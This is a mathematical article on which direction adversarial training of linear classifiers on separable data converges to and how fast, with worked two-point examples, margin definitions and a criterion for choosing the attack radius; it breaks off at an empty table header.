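# Which linear classifier adversarial training converges to on separable data, and how fast

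## Margins, dual norms and the worst-case loss

Adversarial training aims to fit a classifier whose output stays the same under small, deliberately harmful changes to the input. At every step, an attack alters each training example in the way that increases the current classifier's loss most, within a fixed limit on size, and the optimiser then updates the classifier on the altered examples. The method was developed mainly for neural networks that classify images, where changes too small for a person to notice can change the output. Much of the exact theory concerns a simpler case, the linear classifier on data that some hyperplane (a flat boundary) separates without error. Many hyperplanes separate such data, and each can drive the training loss to zero, but the optimiser converges to a particular one. Which one it reaches, and after how many steps, depends on how the size of a change is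 measured, how large a change the attack may make, and which optimiser is used.

Linear models also need protection from adversarial attacks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s and measured an error rate of 1.6%. When they shifted every pixel by a quarter of its range in the most damaging direction, the error rate rose to 99%. They attributed this to small changes adding up across the inputs. If a model has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, an attack that moves each input by ε moves the output by εmn, which grows with n even if ε stays fixed.

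### Linear classifiers on separable data

A linear classifier has one weight per input coordinate. It computes w·x, the sum of the products of weights and inputs, and answers +1 or −1 according to the sign. Folding the label y_i into the input x_i gives the signed example z_i = y_i x_i, and z_i·w is positive exactly when w classifies example i correctly. The data are separable when some w makes every z_i·w positive. The classifier has no intercept, so the boundary w·x = 0 passes through the origin. Appending a constant 1 to each input adds an intercept, but Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the limit of gradient descent then minimises the intercept along with the other weights, and so differs from the usual support vector machine.

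Two losses dominate the theory. The exponential loss of an example is exp(−z_i·w), and the logistic loss is ln(1 + exp(−z_i·w)). They differ a good deal on misclassified examples and hardly at all on examples with large z_i·w, where both shrink like an exponential. Clean training means minimising the sum L(w) of such losses over the unperturbed data. (Some papers take the average, which only rescales the step size.)

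A dataset of two points, z_1 = (1/2, 1/4) and z_2 = (1/2, 1/2), is enough to show most of what follows. The attack may change each coordinate by at most ε. Feng and Paudice (2026) constructed this example in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, using ε = 1/4, to show that their convergence rate is tight. Both labels are +1, which loses no generality because an input at −z with label −1 gives the same signed example.

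### The worst-case loss in closed form

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, cast adversarial training as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation. For the linear classifier with exponential loss it reads

min over w of Σ_i max over ‖δ_i‖_q ≤ ε of exp(−y_i (x_i + δ_i)·w).

The inner maximisation finds the worst perturbation δ_i of each example for the current weights, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights. The size of each perturbation, measured in the attack norm ℓ_q, can be at most the radius ε. An ℓ2 attack can move an example a Euclidean distance of up to ε, while an ℓ∞ attack can change every coordinate by up to ε. For a neural network, training can usually only approximate the inner maximum, by taking a few steps of gradient ascent, but for a linear classifier the maximum has a formula in terms of the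 dual norm.

The dual of a norm ‖·‖ assigns to w the largest value of δ·w over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1, which is the most that a perturbation of size one can add to the classifier's output. Under the ℓ2 norm, the best δ points along w and gives δ·w = ‖w‖_2, so ℓ2 is its own dual. Under the ℓ∞ norm, each coordinate of δ can vary independently between −1 and 1. The best choice is δ_j = sign(w_j), which gives δ·w = Σ_j |w_j| = ‖w‖_1, so the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1. In general, the dual of ℓ_q is ℓ_p with 1/p + 1/q = 1, where 1/∞ counts as zero.

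The closed form now takes two steps. The loss falls as z_i·w rises, so the worst perturbation is the one that lowers z_i·w the most. Multiplying a perturbation by a label of ±1 leaves its size alone, so by the definition of the dual norm the largest possible reduction is exactly ε‖w‖_p. Hence

max over ‖δ_i‖_q ≤ ε of exp(−y_i (x_i + δ_i)·w) = exp(−z_i·w + ε‖w‖_p),

and the worst-case logistic loss is ln(1 + exp(−z_i·w + ε‖w‖_p)) by the same argument. The attack subtracts one common vector from every signed example: εw/‖w‖_2 for an ℓ2 attack, ε sign(w) for an ℓ∞ attack. With ε = 1/4 and two positive weights, it moves the points of the small dataset to (1/4, 0) and (1/4, 1/4).

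Goodfellow and his co-authors had already derived the ℓ∞ version for logistic regression, although their printed formula multiplies the norm term by the label, which is right only for y = 1. They compared it with ℓ1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖_1 to the loss. In adversarial training the norm is inside the loss, so its contribution to the gradient shrinks as the classifier becomes confident, but the data's contribution shrinks by the same factor. With the exponential loss, the worst-case loss summed over examples equals exp(ε‖w‖_p) L(w), whose logarithm is ln L(w) + ε‖w‖_p. The norm term therefore continues to influence the direction of w however small the loss becomes.

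Each round of adversarial training perturbs the examples, holds them fixed and takes an ordinary gradient step. Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, used Danskin's theorem to connect this procedure with the closed form of the worst-case loss. Where the worst perturbation is unique, the gradient of the maximum is the gradient of the loss at that perturbation. Each round is therefore a gradient step on the closed form, which is convex and involves no maximization over perturbations. The only complication is that ‖w‖_1 is not differentiable where a weight is zero. Feng and Paudice take the slope of |w_j| to be 0 there, as PyTorch does.

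### Margins

The worst attack brings example i to the boundary when ε‖w‖_p equals z_i·w, that is, at radius z_i·w / ‖w‖_p. This ratio is the distance from the example to the boundary in the attack norm. The attack-norm margin of w is the smallest such distance,

min_i z_i·w / ‖w‖_p,

and γ_q denotes its largest value over all w. A classifier that attains γ_q is a dual-norm max-margin classifier, so called because the dual norm divides the weights. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, restate an older result from robust optimisation by which three problems have the same solutions up to scale:

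- find the classifier that withstands the largest radius;
- maximise min_i z_i·w subject to ‖w‖_p ≤ 1;
- minimise ‖w‖_p subject to z_i·w ≥ 1 for every i.

In the two-point dataset, the direction (2, 1) has products 1.25 and 1.5 with z_1 and z_2. Its ℓ1 norm is 3, so its attack-norm margin is 1.25/3, about 0.417. The direction (1, 0) has product 1/2 with both points and ℓ1 norm 1, so its margin is 0.5. No direction has a larger margin, because z_1·w is at most the largest coordinate of z_1 times ‖w‖_1. So γ_∞ = 0.5.

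The Euclidean margins rank the two directions in the opposite order, with 1.25/√5 ≈ 0.559 for (2, 1) and 0.5 for (1, 0). The rankings differ because the points within ℓ∞ distance ε of an example fill a square, and a slanted boundary can cut off a corner of the square while staying far from its centre. At ε = 0.45, the square around z_1 has a corner at (0.05, −0.2), which (2, 1) misclassifies and (1, 0) classifies correctly. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the same conflict on test points, where the separator with the largest ℓ2 distance can fail under ℓ∞ perturbations while the separator with the largest ℓ∞ distance succeeds.

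A dual-norm max-margin classifier need not be unique. If z_2 were the only example, every w with non-negative weights, including (1, 0) and (0, 1), would have the same attack-norm margin, 0.5.

Gradient descent brings in a second norm, because it measures its own steps in Euclidean length whatever the attack does. The quantity that goes with this mixture is the robust margin,

min_i (z_i·w − ε‖w‖_p) / ‖w‖_2,

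the Euclidean margin that is left after the worst attack. Its largest value is γ(ε), and the unit vector that attains it is the robust max-margin direction u(ε), the direction towards which gradient descent turns in adversarial training under conditions on the radius and the step size. One can picture it as the ordinary Euclidean max-margin direction for an enlarged dataset, in which a full ball of radius ε in the attack norm replaces each example. At ε = 1/4 the robust margin of (2, 1) is (1.25 − 0.75)/√5, about 0.224, and that of (1, 0) is 0.25. At ε = 0 the formula gives back the Euclidean margin, under which (2, 1) was ahead. The radius alone has changed the order.

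Some papers name a margin after the norm that divides the weights, and others after the norm that measures distance. Soudry and colleagues follow the first convention and write "L1 margin" when the ℓ1 norm divides the weights. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, follow the second and call the same ratio the ℓ∞-norm margin. This difference can make one theorem look like two. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) states that the optimiser Adam converges to the maximum ℓ∞-margin, with ‖w‖_∞ as the divisor, and Fan and Szepesvári (2026) use the same convention in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*. Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024), in *Flavors of Margin*, describe the same result as ℓ1 margin maximisation and explain in a footnote that they depart from established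 terminology on purpose. The "ℓ∞-margin" in these Adam papers measures robustness to ℓ1 attacks, not ℓ∞ attacks, because dividing by ‖w‖_∞ gives distance in ℓ1. The terms "attack-norm margin" and "dual-norm max-margin classifier" avoid this ambiguity by specifying the norm. Where ℓ_q alone labels a margin below, as in γ_q, it is the norm that measures distance.

### Where clean training ends up

On separable data no finite weight vector minimises the clean loss. If w* separates the data, scaling it up makes every z_i·w* arbitrarily large and sends the loss towards zero, but the loss of any finite w is positive. Gradient descent also never comes to rest, because the inner product of w* with the gradient of the exponential loss is −Σ_i exp(−z_i·w) z_i·w*, a sum of strictly negative terms, so the gradient is never zero. Soudry and colleagues proved that, with a small enough step size, the loss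 tends to zero while ‖w‖ grows without bound. The classifier's predictions depend only on the direction of w, not on its norm. In *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) therefore study the limit point of the weights for the squared loss, which has finite minimisers, and the limit direction, the limit of w/‖w‖, for the exponential and logistic losses.

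A w that already separates the data could keep growing without changing direction. Its direction changes because the examples contribute unequally to the gradient. The negative gradient is Σ_i exp(−z_i·w) z_i, so the coefficient on each example falls exponentially in z_i·w. As w grows, a small difference between two of these products becomes a large ratio between their coefficients, and the examples with the smallest margin, the support vectors, supply nearly all of the gradient. The weights therefore end up as a positive combination of support vectors. Since all other examples lie farther from the boundary, this satisfies the optimality condition of the Euclidean max-margin problem.

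The theorem of Soudry and his co-authors gives the path as well as its end:

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector in Euclidean length with z_i·ŵ ≥ 1 for all i, and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The logarithm comes from the shrinking gradient. Each further unit of z_i·w on the support vectors cuts the gradient by a factor of e, so the next unit takes about e times as many steps. A bounded remainder over a length of order ln t leaves an error in direction of order 1/ln t. (In exceptional datasets the proven bound is ln ln t / ln t.) The loss meanwhile falls like 1/t. To halve the error in direction, gradient descent has to square the number of steps.

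The two-point dataset shows how slow this is. Here ŵ = (1.6, 0.8), with z_1 as the only support vector, so clean training tends to (2, 1)/√5. For the exponential loss, a start at zero and very small steps, one can solve for the whole path. Write w = a z_1 + b z_2, where a and b add up the past pulls of the two examples. The ratio of the current pulls is exp(−(z_2 − z_1)·w) = exp(−a/16 − b/8), and integrating it gives

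b = 8 ln(3 − 2 exp(−a/16)).

As a goes to infinity, b never exceeds 8 ln 3, about 8.8. The contribution of z_2 therefore stays bounded, but its relative size shrinks only as a grows, and a grows like ln t.

| Training time (steps × step size) | Clean loss | Angle between w and (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 0.0029 | 6.9° |
| 10⁶ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.5° |
| 10⁹ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.1° |

At time 10⁶ the point z_2 still pulls about 5% as hard as z_1. Anyone watching the loss would have stopped long before.

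Soudry and colleagues therefore warn that if the limiting classifier misclassifies even one validation example, the growing weights push the validation loss up, although the classifier itself may be improving. They saw this pattern in a convolutional network, a case their theorem does not cover. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, the network's validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 between epochs 50 and 4000, while its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%.

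The 1/ln t rate comes from the fixed step size, not the max-margin problem itself, so enlarging the steps as the gradient shrinks speeds up convergence. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) describes later work in which normalised gradient descent converges at a polynomial rate and an exponentially adaptive learning rate makes convergence linear, meaning that the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. The argument also requires a loss with an exponential tail, because gradient descent does not converge to the max-margin direction when the tail is polynomial.

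Faster steps of this kind do not change the limiting direction. On the two-point dataset, clean gradient descent still converges in direction to (2, 1)/√5. An ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.42 defeats this classifier, although (1, 0) withstands every such attack of radius below 0.5.

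## Setting the attack radius

No linear classifier withstands an ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.5 on the two-point dataset. For any dataset, the corresponding limit is γ_q, the largest attack-norm margin. If the radius is below γ_q, the weights grow without bound and converge only in direction. Above γ_q, the training problem has a finite solution, which can be less robust than the classifier that clean training finds.

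### Computing the limit

Finding γ_q means maximising min_i z_i·w subject to ‖w‖_p ≤ 1, which under an ℓ∞ attack is ‖w‖_1 ≤ 1. Writing t for the smallest product and splitting the weights into positive and negative parts, w = u − v, gives a linear programme:

maximise t subject to z_i·(u − v) ≥ t for every i, Σ_j (u_j + v_j) ≤ 1, u ≥ 0, v ≥ 0.

With d inputs, this linear programme has 2d + 1 variables, and any standard solver can solve it at moderate sizes. *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees* (2024) likewise adds variables to turn a hinge-type loss under an ℓ1 constraint into a linear programme. An ℓ1 attack also gives a linear programme, with constraints −1 ≤ w_j ≤ 1, while an ℓ2 attack gives the quadratic programme of the ordinary support vector machine without intercept.

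The two-point dataset used so far is a special case, so we also use a second pair, the signed examples (3, 1) and (1, 2), under an ℓ∞ attack. The programme's solution is w = (1/3, 2/3), whose inner product with both points is 5/3, so γ_∞ = 5/3.

To check that no other w does better, take any non-negative coefficients a_i that sum to 1. The smallest of the products z_i·w is at most their weighted average, so

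min_i z_i·w ≤ (Σ_i a_i z_i)·w ≤ ‖Σ_i a_i z_i‖_q ‖w‖_p.

The attack norm of any weighted average of the signed examples is therefore an upper bound on γ_q, and by the minimax theorem the smallest of these bounds equals γ_q. So γ_q is the distance, in the attack norm, from the origin to the convex hull of the signed examples. For the new pair, one third of (3, 1) plus two thirds of (1, 2) is (5/3, 5/3), whose ℓ∞ norm is 5/3.

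The perturbed data stay separable exactly when ε < γ_q. If ε < γ_q, the attack cannot move any example across the boundary of the dual-norm max-margin classifier, because every example lies at least γ_q from it. If ε ≥ γ_q, the attack can shift all the signed examples by subtracting the point of their convex hull nearest the origin, which has size γ_q. The shifted hull contains the origin, so some weighted average of the shifted examples is zero, and no w can have a positive inner product with all of them.

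Adding examples can only enlarge the hull, so it never increases γ_q. The value computed on a subsample is therefore an upper bound on γ_q for the full dataset.

*Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives a condition that avoids the linear programme. It requires ε to be smaller than the attack-norm margin of the Euclidean max-margin classifier, which is the limit of clean training. This is sufficient because γ_q is the largest attack-norm margin of any classifier, but it is not necessary. On the running dataset, the condition allows radii only up to 0.417, although the true limit is 0.5. On the new pair, it gives the exact limit because clean training also converges to the direction (1, 2).

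In high dimension, the sufficient radius can be much smaller than γ_∞. For a single signed example with 10,000 inputs, one equal to 1 and the others to 0.01, the sufficient radius is about 0.02, while γ_∞ is 1. The convergence theorems that Wang and colleagues prove for adversarial training require ε to be smaller still, below a half or a third of the sufficient radius, depending on the algorithm.

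### The loss below, above and at γ_q

Li and colleagues proved that below the limit, when ε < γ_q, the exponential worst-case loss has infimum 0 and, as in clean training, no finite w attains it. To see why the infimum is 0, let u attain γ_q with ‖u‖_p = 1, and take w = αu. The loss of every example is then at most exp(−α(γ_q − ε)), which tends to zero as α grows.

If ε > γ_q, every w has some example with z_i·w ≤ γ_q‖w‖_p. With n examples, the average worst-case loss is therefore at least

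(1/n) exp((ε − γ_q)‖w‖_p),

which grows without bound as w does, so the minimum lies at a finite w. Comparing this bound with the loss at w = 0, which is 1, shows that the minimiser satisfies ‖w‖_p ≤ ln n / (ε − γ_q). Li and colleagues also state that the minimiser is unique. That can fail under an ℓ∞ attack: if one input duplicates another, weight can move between the two copies without changing the loss.

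For the pair (3, 1), (1, 2), the minimiser is w = (½ ln((3 − ε)/(ε − 1)), 0) when ε is between 5/3 and 2.

| Radius ε | Minimiser | Lowest average worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| below 5/3 | none | 0, never attained |
| 5/3 | every w ≥ 0 with 2w_1 − w_2 = ln 2 | 0.945 |
| 1.8 | (0.203, 0) | 0.980 |
| 1.9 | (0.100, 0) | 0.995 |
| 2 or more | (0, 0) | 1 |

At ε = 1.8, the minimiser points along (1, 0), which has an attack-norm margin of only 1. Clean training converges to the direction (1, 2), which has a margin of 5/3. Setting ε just 8% above the limit γ_q therefore produces a less robust classifier than training with no attack. Above γ_q, the attack can make any w misclassify at least one example, so the minimiser balances losses across examples instead of maximising the distance to the nearest one.

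The case ε = γ_q belongs to neither regime, and Li and colleagues leave it out. In this case, every w has an example whose worst-case product is zero or negative. The loss on that example is at least 1, so the average loss is at least 1/n. Whether a minimiser exists depends on the data. The new pair has a ray of minimisers. The one-dimensional examples 1 and 2 with ε = 1 have none, because their average loss for positive w is (1 + exp(−w))/2, which approaches 1/2 but never reaches it.

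Tsilivis and colleagues call a dataset separable at radius ε when its largest margin is at least ε. They prove that under steepest descent the weights approach the largest possible robust margin, but only when the largest margin is strictly greater than ε. On the new pair at ε = 5/3, the largest possible robust margin is zero, but gradient descent with infinitesimal steps stops at a finite w that misclassifies (1, 2) under attack.

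### The equivalent penalty

Above γ_q, adversarial training with the exponential loss has the same solution as clean training with an explicit penalty on the dual norm. At the minimiser ŵ, some slope s of the norm ‖·‖_p satisfies

Σ_i exp(−z_i·ŵ + ε‖ŵ‖_p)(−z_i + εs) = 0.

The factor exp(ε‖ŵ‖_p) is common to all terms and cancels. Writing L̄ for the average clean loss, what remains is ∇L̄(ŵ) + εL̄(ŵ)s = 0, the condition for minimising

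L̄(w) + λ‖w‖_p with λ = εL̄(ŵ).

(The λ printed in the proof by Li and colleagues still includes the cancelled factor.) For the new pair at ε = 1.8, the clean loss at the minimiser is 0.680, so λ = 1.225. The penalty weight depends on the solution, so one cannot calculate it from ε alone in advance. The cancellation depends on the exponential loss. With the logistic loss, the attack changes the examples' coefficients by different factors, so this argument does not give an exact match.

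Conversely, a nonzero solution w of the clean problem with penalty λ also solves the adversarial problem of radius λ/L̄(w). That radius equals the attack norm of a weighted average of the signed examples, so it is never below γ_q. In the new pair, every λ up to 0.884 gives the same radius, 5/3. No penalty of this kind reproduces training at an admissible radius. There, ε influences the direction in which the weights grow.

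In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) had earlier proved a similar-looking equivalence under different assumptions. They considered the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z_i·w), on data that no hyperplane separates, and limited the combined size of all perturbations across the dataset to a budget c. The worst-case loss is then exactly the clean hinge loss plus c times the dual norm of w. Since the data are not separable, every w misclassifies some example. Using the whole budget on that example raises its loss by c times the dual norm, and splitting the budget among several examples cannot raise the loss further.

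Adversarial training instead gives every example its own allowance ε. For the hinge loss, the norm then enters each term separately, giving the objective Σ_i max(0, 1 − z_i·w + ε‖w‖_p), which appears with an intercept in *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018). Xu and colleagues regard perturbation sets with per-example allowances as overly conservative, because the smallest one that contains their shared-budget attack allows a total perturbation of nc and can produce a penalty n times as large. They also fix their penalty weight beforehand, whereas λ above depends on the solution. Their result therefore supports the general link between robustness and regularisation, but it does not describe adversarial training on separable data at an admissible radius.

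### Collapse to zero weights

A still larger radius makes w = 0 optimal. Near zero every example has the same coefficient in the gradient, so only the mean signed example m = (1/n) Σ_i z_i matters. A small move in direction v changes the average worst-case loss at the rate

−m·v + ε‖v‖_p.

This rate is non-negative for every v exactly when ε ≥ ‖m‖_q, by the definition of the dual norm. In that case, w = 0 is a global minimiser because the loss is convex, and the model learns nothing. The logistic loss has the same threshold because it only halves the rate.

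*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) gives the corresponding threshold for the squared loss, ‖Σ_i y_i x_i‖ / Σ_i |y_i|, where ‖·‖ is the attack norm. When the labels are ±1, this is again the attack norm of m.

The mean is one of the weighted averages that bound γ_q from above, so collapse never begins below γ_q. For the new pair, m = (2, 1.5) and the threshold is 2, so radii between 5/3 and 2 give a nonzero finite solution. On the running dataset, m = (0.5, 0.375) and the threshold is 0.5, which equals γ_∞. Increasing ε past 0.5 therefore takes the weights directly from unbounded to zero.

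In regression with noisy outputs, the collapse can help to choose a radius. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) uses a default radius at which random outputs would give zero coefficients, so that the model should not fit pure noise. In a test that predicted a physical trait of wheat from genetic data on 504 lines, ℓ∞ adversarial training with this radius explained 35% of the variance, against 38% for the lasso (regression with an ℓ1 penalty) tuned by cross-validation. That is a reasonable result for a method that needs no tuning. However, the rule is meant to prevent fitting noise and does not ensure ε < γ_q in classification.

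### Signs of too large a radius

The worst-case loss during training can show that a radius is admissible. If ε ≥ γ_q, the average exponential loss is always at least 1/n, and the average logistic loss at least (ln 2)/n. A loss below that bound therefore proves that the radius is admissible, because every example must be correctly classified under the worst attack. A loss that levels off above the bound, or a norm ‖w‖ that stops growing, suggests that the radius is too large. Neither is proof, since progress can be very slow when ε is just below γ_q.

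The clean loss L and its gradient settle more cases. For the exponential loss, −∇L(w)/L(w) is a weighted average of the signed examples, so at every step

min_i z_i·w / ‖w‖_p ≤ γ_q ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖_q / L(w).

The radius is admissible if the left side exceeds ε and too large if the right side is at most ε. At the minimiser for ε = 1.8 in the new pair, the two sides are 1 and 1.8, which correctly rules out that radius. If neither condition holds, solving the linear programme shows whether the radius is admissible.

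Individual weights can also hover around zero. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) analyses this for a linear loss, where each step adds η(y x_j − ε sign(w_j)) to the weight w_j, with η the step size. If ε exceeds the mean of y x_j, the attack term outweighs the data term on average and pulls the weight back to zero, where it oscillates. Under an ℓ∞ attack, a few such weights don't indicate a problem. On the running dataset at the admissible radius 0.4, for example, the second weight hovers around zero while the first grows without bound. When all the weights hover around zero and the average loss stays near its value at w = 0 (1 for the exponential loss, 0.693 for the logistic), the radius has probably passed the collapse threshold.

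If the application requires a radius above γ_q, one must compute the finite minimiser, and plain gradient descent does this slowly because the norm term has kinks. Ribeiro and colleagues replace that term with an extra variable constrained to be at least ε‖w‖_p. This makes the objective smooth and improves the error bound after k steps from order 1/√k to 1/k, or to 1/k² with momentum. For an admissible radius, no finite minimiser exists, and how far below γ_q to set ε depends on the direction one wants and the number of iterations available.

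## Predicting the direction that gradient descent reaches

One can compute the direction that adversarial training will reach at any admissible radius without running the training. Li, Fang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent Based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, the conference version of their 2019 preprint, that with exact ℓ_q attacks and ε < γ_q, gradient descent converges to the robust max-margin direction u(ε), whose robust margin is γ(ε).

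If we picture a ball around each example, the attack determines the shape and size of the balls. The margin is Euclidean because the optimiser is gradient descent, and other optimisers lead to a different margin.

The theorem assumes the exponential loss, examples of Euclidean length at most 1, a start at w = 0 and a constant step size (after the first step) small enough that the worst-case loss falls at every step. The main argument treats attack norms strictly between ℓ1 and ℓ∞. For ℓ∞ attacks, Li and colleagues replace each |w_j| in the dual norm by √(w_j² + κ), prove convergence for every κ > 0 and then let κ go to zero. But the step size in their proof also goes to zero with κ, so the proof does not quite cover the exact attack with a fixed step. Feng and Paudice closed this gap by proving the same limit for exact ℓ∞ attacks and the logistic loss, with any constant step size.

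### How the limit arises

With the exponential loss, a step of size η is

w(t+1) = w(t) + η Σ_i c_i(t) (z_i − ε s(t)), where c_i(t) = exp(−z_i·w(t) + ε‖w(t)‖_p).

Here s(t) is the slope of the dual norm at w(t). The vector z_i − ε s(t) is example i after the worst attack, and its coefficient c_i(t) is positive. Starting from zero, w(t) is therefore always a non-negative combination of perturbed examples, so it lies in the cone that they span. The slope depends only on the direction of w(t). Once the direction settles, the perturbed examples stop moving. (Under an ℓ∞ attack a weight can keep changing sign, and then the average of its slopes takes the place of s.)

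The norm must grow. By the definition of γ(ε), no perturbation of size ε or less can bring the product of an example with u(ε) below γ(ε). Each step therefore advances w by at least ηγ(ε) Σ_i c_i(t) along u(ε). This progress can slow down but never stop. If w has advanced by v along u(ε), at least one example has a worst-case product of at most γ(ε)v, so its coefficient is still at least exp(−γ(ε)v). For the logistic loss, where the coefficient is at least half as large, Feng and Paudice obtain

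w(t)·u(ε) ≥ ln(1 + ηγ(ε)²t/2) / γ(ε),

which grows without bound.

Now suppose that w/‖w‖_2 settles on some direction ū. The attack's contribution ε‖w‖_p is common to all the coefficients and cancels from their ratios, so the examples with the smallest product z_i·ū come to supply nearly all further growth, as in clean training. Since the norm is unbounded, everything the other examples contributed becomes negligible. In the limit,

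ū = Σ_i a_i (z_i − ε s), with a_i ≥ 0 and a_i = 0 unless z_i·ū is the smallest product.

It remains to recognise this as the solution of an optimisation problem. The robust counterpart of the support vector machine is

minimise ‖w‖_2 subject to z_i·w ≥ 1 + ε‖w‖_p for every i.

Its solution ŵ is the shortest vector whose products all stay at 1 or more under attack, and it equals u(ε)/γ(ε). If one minimises ½‖w‖_2² instead, which has the same solution, the first-order optimality conditions (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker or KKT conditions) are:

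- w = Σ_i a_i (z_i − ε s), where s is a slope of ‖·‖_p at w;
- a_i ≥ 0 and z_i·w ≥ 1 + ε‖w‖_p for every i;
- a_i = 0 for every example whose constraint holds with room to spare.

The limit ū already has this form except for its scale. Let ρ be its smallest worst-case product, min_i z_i·ū − ε‖ū‖_p. Taking the inner product of ū with both sides of its own formula gives 1 = ρ Σ_i a_i, so ρ is positive and ū/ρ satisfies all the conditions. The problem is convex, so every point that satisfies them is a solution, and there is only one shortest vector. Hence ū = u(ε). (Li and colleagues take a slightly different route, first scaling the limit so that its smallest clean product is 1. The factor that then gives ŵ is 1/(1 − ε‖w‖_p), and the 1 + ε‖w‖_p printed in the preprint is a slip.)

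### Proving that the direction converges

The derivation so far assumes that the direction settles at all. The proof by Li and colleagues removes this assumption by comparing the fall in the loss with the distance that the weights travel. The inner product of the negative gradient with u(ε) is at least γ(ε) times the worst-case loss, so the length of the gradient is too. With small steps, a step of length ℓ therefore lowers the logarithm of the loss by at least γ(ε)ℓ, apart from errors whose sum stays bounded. After a path of total length S, every worst-case product is at least γ(ε)S − C for some constant C. The norm of w cannot exceed S, so the robust margin of w is at least

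γ(ε) − C/‖w‖_2.

Only u(ε) attains the maximum robust margin γ(ε), so the direction of w must converge to u(ε) as ‖w‖_2 grows.

Large steps can increase the loss, and then this argument fails. Feng and Paudice instead compare w(t) with the reference point ŵ ln(1 + ηγ(ε)²t/2), which moves out along u(ε). Because the loss is convex, each step increases the squared distance between the two by at most the squared length of the step plus 2η times the reference point's excess loss. The reference point's loss is of order 1/t, so its contributions sum to order ln t, and the squared step lengths sum to at most the same order. The distance between w(t) and the reference point is therefore at most of order √(ln t), while both have length of order ln t, so their directions converge. Refining the comparison gives a faster rate.

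### The mixed-norm form

The attack can move from the constraints into the objective. Li and colleagues show that u(ε) also has the direction of the solution to

minimise ‖w‖_2 + λ(ε)‖w‖_p subject to z_i·w ≥ 1 for every i,

for a suitable weight λ(ε) ≥ 0. They do not give its value, but it follows from the KKT conditions. Taking the inner product of the first condition with ŵ gives Σ_i a_i = ‖ŵ‖_2². Moving the term with s to the left and dividing by ‖ŵ‖_2 then gives

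ŵ/‖ŵ‖_2 + ε‖ŵ‖_2 s = Σ_i (a_i/‖ŵ‖_2) z_i.

The left side is the slope of ‖w‖_2 + λ‖w‖_p with λ = ε‖ŵ‖_2. Since ‖ŵ‖_2 = 1/γ(ε),

λ(ε) = ε/γ(ε).

For clean training, λ is zero and only the Euclidean norm matters. As ε approaches γ_q, the robust margin γ(ε) goes to zero and λ grows without bound, so the dual norm dominates. In between, the limit is a compromise between the optimiser's norm and the dual of the attack norm. Adversarial training above γ_q is also equivalent to a problem with the dual norm in its objective, but there the norm is a penalty traded off against the training loss. Below γ_q, the classifier must satisfy every data constraint, and the norm only determines which separating classifier gradient descent reaches.

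The mixed norm also has a geometric meaning. If each example is surrounded by a ball of radius ε in the attack norm, the limit is the separating classifier whose boundary has the greatest Euclidean distance to the nearest ball. That distance is γ(ε).

### The nearest point of the enlarged hull

If a closed convex set does not contain the origin, the unit vector that maximizes the smallest inner product with the set's points has the direction of the point nearest the origin, and the maximum equals that point's Euclidean distance from the origin. For the convex hull of the attack balls, this vector is u(ε) and the distance is γ(ε). The hull expands as ε grows, and it reaches the origin at ε = γ_q.

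Every point of this hull is a weighted average of the signed examples, moved by some δ of size at most ε. One can therefore find u(ε) by solving

minimise ‖Σ_i a_i z_i − δ‖_2 subject to a_i ≥ 0, Σ_i a_i = 1, ‖δ‖_q ≤ ε.

At the optimum, the vector inside the norm points along u(ε). Under an ℓ∞ attack, the last constraint is −ε ≤ δ_j ≤ ε for every input j, so squaring the objective gives a quadratic programme with one variable per example and one per input. The coefficients a_i show which examples determine the direction.

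For ℓ∞ attacks one can also eliminate δ by hand. Write x for the optimal weighted average of the examples. The best δ moves each coordinate of x towards zero by ε, or all the way to zero if it is closer than that. The weight on input j is thus proportional to

sign(x_j) max(|x_j| − ε, 0).

Any input whose average is within ε of zero gets zero weight in the direction. Feng and Paudice give the formula directly for a single signed example, where there is no average to optimise and x equals the example.

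The effect can be large in high dimension. In the signed example with 10,000 inputs, one equal to 1 and the others to 0.01, clean training gives each weak input 1% of the strong input's weight. Together, the weak inputs still make up 99% of the weights' ℓ1 norm, which determines how much an ℓ∞ attack can lower the classifier's score. Training at ε = 0.005 raises the attack-norm margin only from about 0.02 to 0.029, but at ε = 0.01 the weak inputs drop out of the limit and the margin rises to 1, the largest possible.

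### The path on the running dataset

The convex hull of z_1 = (1/2, 1/4) and z_2 = (1/2, 1/2) is the vertical segment between them. Moving its points towards zero by ε in each coordinate shows that z_1 ends up nearest the origin, so for ε up to 1/4

u(ε) is proportional to (1/2 − ε, 1/4 − ε).

The second coordinate reaches zero at ε = 1/4. For ε from 1/4 up to γ_∞ = 1/2, the direction is (1, 0) and the robust margin is 1/2 − ε.

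| Radius ε | Limiting direction | Robust margin γ(ε) | Attack-norm margin | λ(ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
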